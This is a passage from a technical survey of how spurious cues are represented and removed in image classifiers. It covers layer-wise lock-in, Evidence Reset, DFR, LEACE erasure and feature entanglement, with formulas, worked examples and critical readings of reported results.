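$$\tilde h_l=(1-M_l)\odot h_l+M_l\odot h'_l ,$$

and the remaining layers turn this mixture into a new score $z_c^{(l)}$. Each layer gets its own test, starting from the two original runs. Two measures follow:

$$L_l=\frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\,\|h_l(u)-h'_l(u)\|}{\sum_u \|h_l(u)-h'_l(u)\|},\qquad W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x')} .$$

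Locality, $L_l$, is the share of the difference between the two runs that remains where the cue was. Withdrawability, $W_l$, is the share of the cue's effect that replacing the activations there removes. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5 for the picture and 2 for the copy. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the picture's score to 2.3, withdrawability is 2.7/3, or 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 4.7, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the cue's effect reaches the output through other positions.

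Wang and Lu treat locality as having declined once it stays at or below half its first value for two layers. They define lock-in as withdrawability staying at or below 0.2 for three layers. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Dataset and network | Locality declines before lock-in | Images with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
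| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The first column covers only images in which both events occur. In those images, the cue's trace usually spreads first, while its original place still controls most of its effect. Somewhat past the middle of the network, correcting the activations at that place stops working. Two other datasets gave similar figures, with the trace spreading first in 77–82% of cases. The exact depth depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the median over the two main datasets from 0.62 to 0.69.

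### How local is a background?

In Waterbirds the cue is the entire background, and the two measures behave oddly for a cue that large. If the background fills 80% of the picture, locality starts near 1 and falls only to 0.8 when the difference between the two runs spreads evenly over all positions. For locality to fall to 0.5 in a ResNet, the two runs would have to differ four times as much at the average bird position as at the average background position. In a transformer, part of that drop could come from the extra token that represents the whole image, because Wang and Lu always count it as outside the cue.

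The lock-in result is even stranger for the ResNet-50. This network averages over positions just before the linear classifier, so after the last block, withdrawability is exactly the share of the background cue's effect that comes through background positions. A value of 0.2 there would mean that four fifths of the cue's effect came through the positions covering the bird, which fills only a fifth of the picture. This is possible, because every late position depends on a large part of the image, but it is a strong claim.

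Wang and Lu also enlarged the background masks by one, two and four rings of positions, and report that lock-in came later but remained common. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the grids. If background surrounds the bird, a mask enlarged by four rings covers the whole 7 by 7 grid of the last stage, so the replacement reproduces the run on the copy and withdrawability must be 1. On the 14 by 14 grid of the previous stage, the enlarged mask covers any bird up to eight positions across.

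Their other controls are more reassuring. Swapping the background for another of the same type did not produce the pattern, so the pattern isn't a general effect of editing pictures. The depths of lock-in for 2,312 images had a rank correlation of 0.79 between two different rules for choosing the new background. Replacing random regions of the same size as the cue didn't produce the pattern either, but this control can't be run on a background that fills more than half of the picture. The object beside the car in UrbanCars would be a better test of a local cue, but the lock-in figures for UrbanCars combine objects with backgrounds.

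### Evidence Reset and last-layer retraining

If local correction stops working partway through the network, a repair should act before that point. Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset does this while keeping the classifier frozen. A small selector network takes the image and a mask of the cue, and outputs either a layer to repair or "no change". At the selected layer, a second network discards the activations under the mask and reconstructs them from the surrounding ones. In Waterbirds, the mask covers the background, so the reconstruction uses little more than the bird. For each training image, the selector's target is the layer before lock-in with the highest value of $(1-L_l)W_l$, where the cue has begun to spread but can still be controlled from its original location.

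To measure how much of the cue's influence remains, they compare class probabilities:

$$R=\frac{D(p_{\text{repaired}},\,p')}{D(p,\,p')} .$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the original network's probabilities for the image and the copy, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A residual of 0 means that the repaired prediction equals the prediction for the copy. The table gives averages over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

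| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| DFR (last-layer retraining) | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Cue removed from the picture itself | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

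On Waterbirds, the residual is 0.61 with DFR and 0.14 with Evidence Reset. Wang and Lu take such differences to mean that a late correction changes the final answer without removing the cue's accumulated influence. This fits the finding that DFR hardly changes neurons' s-scores, but the residuals are questionable. By the formula, an unmodified network should have a residual of 1. It does in two of their other tables, but the value in this one is 0.89. Removing the cue from the picture should give 0, or close to 0 if the new background differs from the copy's, but the table gives 0.36. They also don't explain how they applied the formula to DFR. If they used DFR's own predictions for the image and the copy, its residual would be 1 by definition.

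Evidence Reset also has an advantage on this measure because, unlike DFR, it is trained with a term that pulls its predictions towards those for the copy.

The copy is not free of the cue, either. In Waterbirds, it shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background, so a perfect reset would give a waterbird on water the prediction for that bird on land, which the original network often gets wrong. Yet accuracy on images with matching backgrounds stayed at 97.2%, probably because the reconstruction network, which has about 4.4 million weights for the ResNet-50, also trains on the correct labels. It could then write information about the bird into the background positions, which would improve accuracy without withdrawing the cue.

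To check lock-in, Wang and Lu tried the trained reconstruction at every layer. The best layer came before lock-in for 83–91% of images, and the best earlier layer beat the best later one by 6.1 to 8.6 points of worst-group accuracy. But they had trained each image's reconstruction only at a layer before lock-in, which put the later layers at a disadvantage. The decline was also gradual, with the reset giving the correct class for 94.1% of images one layer before lock-in, 91.8% at lock-in and 89.2% one layer after.

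The largest practical limitation of Evidence Reset is that it needs a mask for every image it processes. When large holes removed 40% of the mask's area on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.7%. The 85.4% is already well below the 93.8% in the table, and Wang and Lu do not explain the difference. If there are two cues, each needs its own mask. On UrbanCars, resetting only the background slightly increased the network's dependence on the object, while resetting the background and then the object raised worst-group accuracy to 80.1%.

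### Erasing what a probe can read

The same work directly compares probes, ablation and replacement on the same frozen networks, which is rare. After each intervention, Wang and Lu trained a new probe to predict the cue from the penultimate layer, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The LEACE intervention transforms activations so that linear classifiers can no longer detect a chosen feature. The figures are averages over both datasets and both networks.

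| Change to the activations under the mask | Probe accuracy | Residual | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 | 61.8% |
| Set to zero | 75.8% | 0.47 | 78.8% |
| Set to the training average | 69.3% | 0.38 | 80.6% |
| LEACE | 50.9% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| Replaced from the copy, at one fixed layer | 55.2% | 0.19 | 84.2% |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 0.16 | 85.6% |

Setting activations to zero worked worst, as expected if this produces activations that the later layers did not receive in training. Replacing activations with those from the copy brought the prediction much closer to the copy's prediction than LEACE did, although the probe could detect the cue slightly better after replacement than after LEACE. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how completely an intervention works.

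Wang and Lu conclude that a cue can keep influencing the decision when linear classifiers can barely detect it. This is harder to support at the penultimate layer, because the network's last layer is itself a linear classifier. If no linear classifier can tell land from water there, the background type can't shift the scores in a consistent direction. The residual of 0.28 may come from other details of the particular background, or from damage that LEACE did to core features. There is much stronger evidence that a cue can have little influence even when linear classifiers can detect it, since DFR produces this result.

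### Camera traces

Some cues can't be outlined with a mask because they aren't confined to one part of the picture. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces left in the pixels by image processing, such as JPEG compression and resizing, and by the camera, such as its make and aperture. These traces can predict what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

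Researchers tested whether image encoders record how an image was processed or which camera took it, and separately whether this information affects classification. An encoder is a network whose output, a list of numbers, is used for other tasks. For the first test, they used a linear probe to measure how well this output revealed the processing or the camera. For the second, they classified each ImageNet test image by its most similar training images, twice. In one run, the training images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image, and all others had a different one. In the other run, the training images of the wrong classes shared its setting. Any difference in accuracy must come from the processing, because the images' content is the same in both runs.

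To control how strongly compression correlated with class, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 settings, randomly assigned one to each class, and trained ResNet-50s on versions that differed in how many images followed the assignment. With no correlation, the probe did little better than chance. As the correlation rose, compression became easier to read and interfered more with classification. Resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to read, although only compression had been tied to the classes. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general, which would make it hard to identify a separate detector for each trace.

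The two measures diverged for encoders trained on captioned images. There were three training sets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Interference was consistently highest with the strongest association and tended to be lowest with the weakest, but the probe results showed no clear trend. Someone using only the probe would probably have missed the effect. Since both measures use the encoder's final output, they do not show which layers pick up the traces.

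Blurring the training images made ordinary ImageNet networks less sensitive to processing but barely changed their sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion greatly reduced sensitivity to both.

### Removing tokens from a transformer

Transformers allow an ablation without artificial values, because they accept any number of tokens. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete one of a picture's 196 tokens at a time from the input of a ViT-B/16. The influence $z_k$ of token $k$ is the amount by which its deletion lowers the probability of the correct class. They then compare tokens outside and inside the box that human annotators drew around the object:

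$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean}_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}}\;z_k}{\text{mean}_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}}\;z_k},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}}\;z_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}}\;z_k} .$$

A value above 1 means the surroundings influence the prediction more than the object does. The researchers applied both indices to three versions of the network, one trained with labels and two pretrained without them, using the methods DINO and MAE. On 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. All three had the same architecture, so the way a network is trained affects how much it uses the surroundings.

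Kang and colleagues also conclude that predictions depend more on the surroundings when images are misclassified. M-TSI supports this, with values of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84 on images that at least one network got wrong. A-TSI rose for DINO but fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for the supervised network and from 0.61 to 0.49 for MAE. Object size also affects M-TSI. If the box covers 20 tokens, the largest of the 176 values outside it will tend to exceed the largest of the 20 inside, even if influence is random.

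A box is also an imperfect outline of the core features. Some images of rapeseed have a box around only a few plants in a field full of them. The class "space bar", which had the highest M-TSI for the supervised network among correctly classified images, consists of pictures of keyboards. The networks may be relying on the rapeseed and keyboards themselves, but the index counts everything outside the box as spurious.

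Deleting single tokens works best for small cues, such as the watermarks that Kang and colleagues found in images with high scores. A forest covers many tokens, and a network can recognise it without any one of them, so each token's influence may be close to zero even when the prediction depends on the forest as a whole.

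## How entanglement affects the removal of bias

Pruning a network, refitting its last layer and erasing a direction from its activations all depend on reducing the cue's influence without losing the core feature. Papers use "entanglement" for several situations that make this difficult. A neuron may respond to both features, or the directions that represent them may overlap, so removing one weakens the other. The task may also require the cue, in which case removing it would lower accuracy even if the network kept the two features separate.

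### Neurons that respond to both features

Reweighting can succeed where pruning fails, as a made-up example shows. Let $c$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $s$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose the penultimate layer has two neurons, which output $c+s$ and $c-s$.

| Image | $c+s$ | $c-s$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 2 | 2 |
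| Landbird on land | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Deleting either neuron leaves the classifier unable to tell two of the groups apart, because $c+s$ is the same for both minority groups and $c-s$ is the same for both majority groups. But a last layer that gives both neurons equal weight computes $2c$, which depends only on the bird. This may be why DFR worked on the vision transformer of Le and colleagues, in which no clear set of neurons focused on the cue alone. Reweighting works only if the neurons mix the features in different proportions. If one output $c+s$ and the other $2c+2s$, no weighting could separate the bird from the background.

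Nahon and colleagues argue that masking penultimate neurons is unlikely to work unless training has forced the network to separate the cue from the core feature. They prefer to delete individual weights throughout the network. If the background reaches a mixed neuron through its own connection, deleting that connection changes the neuron's output from $c+s$ to $c$. But deleting whole channels throughout the network worked almost as well in their experiments, with 96.7% accuracy on BiasedMNIST at a 99.5% correlation, compared with 97.3% for individual weights. The cue may have had its own channels in earlier layers, even if later neurons mixed it with the digit.

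*Deep Attention Reweighting* measures mixing in a trained ResNet-18. The images show a handwritten digit, which is the cue, joined to a photograph of the object to classify. The researchers swap one half for the same half of another image and add up the absolute changes in the network's output. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from swapping the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change from swapping the digit, the core share is the average of

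$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}} .$$

After standard training, the core share of many channels in the last convolution was near 50%, but at individual positions within a channel it was often close to 0% or 100%. The same channel responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, so averaging over positions mixed the two. The table gives the core share for the final prediction.

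| Network | Core share |
|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an additional layer before the classifier | 83.0% |
| DFR with the last convolution retrained as well | 85.7% |
| Learned weighting of positions | 95.2% |

Reweighting the mixed neurons thus removed less than half of the excess dependence on the digit, while weighting positions before averaging removed nearly all of it. The effect on accuracy was smaller: accuracy on minority images was 67.5% after standard training, 75.6% with DFR and 79.0% with the learned weighting. Swapping the digit can change the classifier's scores without changing its answer, so a higher core share may not correct many errors. On coloured digits, where the cue and the core feature are in the same place, the learned weighting did about as well as DFR.

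### Directions that overlap

Two features can also be hard to separate because their directions are close together. Suppose the activations are $cu+sv$, where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 for the bird and the background, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Projecting out the cue removes each activation's component along $v$. The background disappears, but the bird's direction becomes $u-\cos\theta\,v$, which has length

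$$\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}=\sin\theta .$$

The table illustrates the geometry with angles chosen for the purpose, not measured in a network.

| $\cos\theta$ | Core signal left after projection | Minimum amplification if the core signal is kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 |

A weaker core signal doesn't cause errors by itself, because later layers can scale it up again, but they also scale up the noise. Suppose one neuron outputs $c+0.8s$ and another outputs $0.6s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is the cue, so the cosine between their directions is 0.8. Subtracting 4/3 of the second output from the first gives exactly $c$. But if each neuron also carries independent noise of size 1, the result has noise of size $\sqrt{1+16/9}$, or about 1.67. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear map that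 deletes the cue's direction and leaves the core direction unchanged must amplify some activations by at least $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. If the two directions lie on the same line, no such map exists.

The core and cue directions can be perpendicular even when individual neurons mix the two features. In the example with $c+s$ and $c-s$, the core direction is (1, 1) and the cue direction is (1, −1), so projecting out the cue leaves the core feature intact.

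### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE, the intervention Wang and Lu tested, is a form of linear concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers cannot detect a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor's average loss on a group of examples with the same concept value is at least its loss on the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average activation, the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

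The method subtracts the part of an activation $x$ that varies with the concept:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Among linear maps with a constant term that meet the guarantee, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the map removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

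The contents of that direction depend on the data. Suppose the bird and the background have perpendicular directions and match in 95% of images, with equally many images of each bird type. Images with water backgrounds then have an average activation of 0.9 along the bird's direction and 1 along the background's, while those with land backgrounds average −0.9 and −1. Erasing the background therefore also removes part of the bird. Applying the formula leaves nothing along the background's direction and $c-0.9s$ along the bird's.

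| Image | Share of images | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1.9 |

The average is zero for both backgrounds, so the guarantee holds, but the sign of the value still matches the background in 95% of images because it matches the bird. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking the groups. Among waterbirds alone, a linear classifier can separate land from water perfectly. Across all images, a nonlinear classifier can recover every background, because values beyond ±1 occur only when bird and background disagree. In majority images, the core signal has shrunk to a tenth of its size and could easily disappear in noise. On balanced data, the same formula would remove the background and leave the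 bird intact.

Several variants address these problems. SPLINCE keeps the guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes the condition separately within each class of the task. Because the later layers of deep networks are nonlinear, *LEACE* repeats the erasure at every layer, but each erasure still prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the erased feature.

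Distributional methods aim to make activations fully independent of the cue, but on biased data this severely limits accuracy. A prediction independent of the background matches it in half of the images. In the other half, the prediction can be right about the bird only where bird and background disagree, which happens in 5% of all images, so its accuracy is at most 55%. Balanced data remove this limit, which is a good reason to fit an erasure method on them.

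### Few experiments vary entanglement directly

Samanta and colleagues directly controlled the overlap between two features, but in small autoencoders rather than image classifiers. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. The researchers fixed the cosine between the directions of two features, A and B, at 15 different values and trained 100 networks for each value.

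One experiment compared several ways of removing B in 30 networks where A and B pointed in opposite directions. Detection is the probability that the output for B is higher for an input containing B than for one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Intervention | Detection of B | Squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
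| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both erasure methods more than doubled the error for A. Suppressing B at the output did not harm A, but it left B in the network. Restoring a single constant in the output layer brought detection of B back to 0.820. Last-layer retraining also leaves a cue in the features.

The comparison covers only the extreme case, where theory already predicts that erasing B destroys A. It does not show how much accuracy an image classifier would lose with partial overlap, such as a cosine of 0.3. When Samanta and colleagues also trained the encoder, the network could lose its information about B even if A and B started out perpendicular, so that loss did not require overlap.

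When networks learned their own directions for A and B, the share with the two nearly opposite each other rose from 5% to 48% as the features appeared together less often. A spurious cue and its core feature usually appear together, so we can't infer from this result how much they overlap in classifiers trained on biased data.

More often, researchers infer entanglement from a failed attempt to remove bias. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artefacts in skin-lesion images, including rulers, hair and ink marks. They strengthened the correlation between artefacts and diagnosis in the training set and reversed it in the test set. They then trained a ResNet-18 so that auxiliary classifiers could no longer recognise the artefacts from its features. The chance that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose only from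 44.7% to 51.4%.

Bissoto and colleagues take this as a sign of how entangled the artefacts and the diagnosis are. But they didn't measure entanglement, and the training method may simply have worked badly. They also suspect that the networks use other cues that people can't easily see, which would remain even if the seven artefacts were removed.

### Separating the features during training

The methods above take a trained network's features as given. Standard training does not favor separating a cue from core features if the cue keeps lowering the loss, and Fazla and Hashemi expect the cue's effect to remain evident throughout training. *EnD*, by Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, adds two terms to the training loss that discourage the network from grouping images by the cue. The method needs a cue label for every training image.

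Let $g_{ij}$ be the cosine of the angle between the penultimate-layer outputs of images $i$ and $j$. The terms are

$$R_\perp=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{M_b^2}\sum_{i,j\in b}|g_{ij}|,\qquad R_\parallel=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}g_{ij}.$$

In a batch of $M$ images, $M_b$ have cue value $b$, and there are $B$ cue values. The set $D_i$ contains the images that have the same class as image $i$ but a different cue value. Lowering $R_\perp$ makes the outputs for images with the same cue value closer to perpendicular. Lowering $R_\parallel$ brings together the outputs for images of the same class that have different cue values. Tartaglione and colleagues call this second effect "entangling", but they don't mean the mixing of a cue with a core feature.

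On BiasedMNIST at a 99.7% correlation, standard training reached 33.4% accuracy on balanced images. Adding only $R_\perp$ gave 45.7%, adding only $R_\parallel$ gave 75.4%, and using both gave 83.7%. At this correlation, almost all images with the same background colour show the same digit. $R_\perp$ therefore mostly pushes apart images of the same class, which works against the classification loss and may explain why it helped less. The weakness of $R_\parallel$ is that it needs at least one image in the batch with the same digit and a different colour.

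On CelebA's hair-colour task, accuracy averaged over the four groups rose from 70.3% to 91.2%. On the heavy-makeup task, accuracy on portraits that broke the correlation with gender rose only from 33.8% to 53.7%.

EnD can be used without knowing what the cue looks like. Tartaglione and colleagues used the hospital as the cue label in a set of 898 chest X-rays from two hospitals. Most patients at the first hospital had COVID-19, and most at the second did not. EnD raised accuracy on uninfected patients at the first hospital from 59.3% to 76.3%, and on infected patients at the second from 52.1% to 68.4%. Accuracy on the more common diagnosis fell by about 2 points at the first hospital and 3 points at the second. The gains show that the network relied less on the hospital, but Tartaglione and colleagues did not test whether the cue and core features ended up in separate neurons or directions.

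### When the task needs the cue

No separation method can help if the core features alone don't determine the class. Nahon and colleagues describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The model's biasedness $\phi$ measures how much the network relies on the cue, and the task's biasedness $K$ measures how much the task depends on it. The error from doing without the cue is

$$\varepsilon=K(1-\phi).$$

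Their model assumes that the network makes no errors unrelated to the cue. If the cue matches the label in a share $\rho$ of images, their formula for the probability of a correct answer is

$$\rho\,[1-K(1-\phi)]+(1-\rho)(1-\phi)(1-K).$$

A network that uses only the cue ($\phi=1$) has an accuracy of $\rho$, and one that ignores it ($\phi=0$) has an accuracy of $1-K$. Removing the cue therefore helps only if $K<1-\rho$. This means $K$ must be below 0.1 when the cue matches the label in 90% of images, but only below 0.9 on balanced images of ten classes, where $\rho=0.1$. Removing the cue can thus lower accuracy on images like the training set and raise it on balanced ones.

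Nahon and colleagues conclude that debiasing means finding the right balance between features. But in their formula, accuracy changes linearly with $\phi$, so it is highest when the network uses the cue either fully or not at all. They measure performance by mutual information rather than accuracy, and do not estimate $K$ for any dataset.

Removing a cue can lower accuracy even when the task doesn't need that cue. A digit's shape doesn't depend on its background colour, but FFW can damage a digit classifier by removing colour too aggressively. On BiasedMNIST at a 99% correlation, raising the weight of the colour-removal term from 10 to 200 lowered digit accuracy from 97.8% to 23.3%, while the auxiliary classifier's accuracy at identifying the colour fell only from 15.7% to 10.6%. At the higher weight, the penalty presumably outweighed the classification loss, and the pruning removed core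 features too.

It is harder to tell whether the task needs the cue when the images are photographs. Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the skin lesion with the average training image, which lowered the chance that the network ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one from 86.3% to 81.5%. The result on another collection also fell, from 83.5% to 77.1%, which shouldn't have happened if the network had lost only a cue peculiar to the first collection. The surrounding skin may therefore contain useful evidence. However, a segmentation model drew the lesion outlines in the second collection, and its errors could also have lowered the result.

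Deleting a pattern that misleads the network about one class can also make it worse at recognizing another. Flowers, for example, are spurious for "monarch butterfly" but core for "daisy". Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge whether five important neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were core or spurious. People judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron core and 630 spurious. One neuron that apparently responds to mountains was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano".

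Even a spurious cue can be useful when the object is hard to see. The flame in a picture of a burning match may hide the matchstick, but it is still good evidence that there is one. Singla and colleagues therefore make the network less sensitive to cues rather than deleting them. In some training batches they add noise to the areas outside the core regions, and they penalise the network when its loss is sensitive to the pixels there. In a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions from 52.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall and may have risen slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%.

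### Losing accuracy although the core features suffice

Removing a cue can reduce accuracy even when the core features fully determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights can fit the data in such a model, and training tends to find the one with the smallest weights.

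In their simplest example, the target is $y=2z_1+2z_2$ and the cue is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, so the cue adds no information beyond the two core features. The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without the cue, the smallest solution is $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With the cue, the smallest solution is $z_1+s$, which equals $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. If $\alpha=2$, the cue gives the model the right weight on $z_2$, even though $z_2$ never varied in training. If $\alpha=-2$, the cue doubles the model's error on $z_2$. Khani and Liang also prove that removing the cue may not help even when it is independent of the label.

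They then trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One network also received a label for earrings, which served as the cue.

| Portraits | Share | With earring label | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
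| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by 1 point, while worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26 points. Whether the removal hurts performance depends on which measure matters. The result would also differ if the network lost the cue completely, because both networks could still detect the earrings in the portraits.

The same limitation affects their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits. The target was the left digit, and the right digit matched it in 90% of images. Withholding the right digit's label lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% and raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%. Accuracy on matching pairs was higher, at 94.8%, so the network probably still used the right digit. The gap between the two networks narrowed with more training data, which suggests that part of the gap came from having too few examples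 to learn the core feature well.

Unlabelled data can recover some of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the network with the cue to label 50,000 more images, then trained the network without the cue on those labels. Average accuracy on the digit pairs returned to 92.7%, but accuracy on mismatched pairs fell back to 56.7%. The second network had evidently learned some of the first network's bias from the labels.

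### Several cues at once

Removing one cue can increase a network's reliance on another. In the linear models of Khani and Liang, two cues that point the same way in the training data both contribute to fitting it. In one of their examples, each cue has a weight of 2/3, and removing either raises the other's weight to 1. On CelebA, they measured how much accuracy fell if a network had to be right for both possible values of the earring label. It fell by 15.4 points when the network also received hair colour and 16.8 points when it did not, a small difference.

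Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, compare removing shortcuts to a game of whack-a-mole, because suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Wang and Lu saw a slight effect of this kind when they reset only the background.

Pruning has particular trouble when a dataset contains two spurious cues. In Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of each digit's background have separate colours, which match the digit in 99% and 95% of training images respectively. If the two colours vary independently, both disagree with the digit in one image in 2,000. The table's results for FFW, which used balanced data, come from Nahon and colleagues, and those for standard training and BISE come from De Moura Matos and colleagues. The average gives the four groups equal weight.

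| Method | Both match | Only left matches | Only right matches | Neither matches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% | 58.2% |
| BISE | 100% | 88.8% | 44.5% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| BISE with fine-tuning | 100% | 97.5% | 71.1% | 13.7% | 70.6% |
| FFW | 34.6% | 35.2% | 39.9% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

BISE alone improved the average by only 2.1 points. It reduced reliance on the left colour, but accuracy on images where neither colour matched stayed below the 10% expected from guessing. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that pruning does not easily disentangle interacting cues and that fine-tuning helps but requires more computation.

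FFW made accuracy nearly equal across the groups and raised worst-group accuracy to 34.6%, a far larger gain than BISE's, but it lowered average accuracy by more than 20 points. De Moura Matos and colleagues rank BISE above FFW by average accuracy; ranking them by worst-group accuracy would reverse the order. The low accuracy of FFW's subnetwork means either that standard training had produced few usable digit features or that the pruning deleted them along with the colour features. It can't mean that the task needs the colour cues, because colour doesn't determine the digit.

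Balancing the data across both spurious cues, the background and the object, works better when the core feature is in a separate part of the image. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, accuracy on UrbanCars minority images was 73.0% after standard training, 87.1% with DFR and 89.7% with the learned weighting of positions. Both methods used data in which neither cue predicted the type of car, so the network couldn't gain accuracy by switching from one shortcut to the other.
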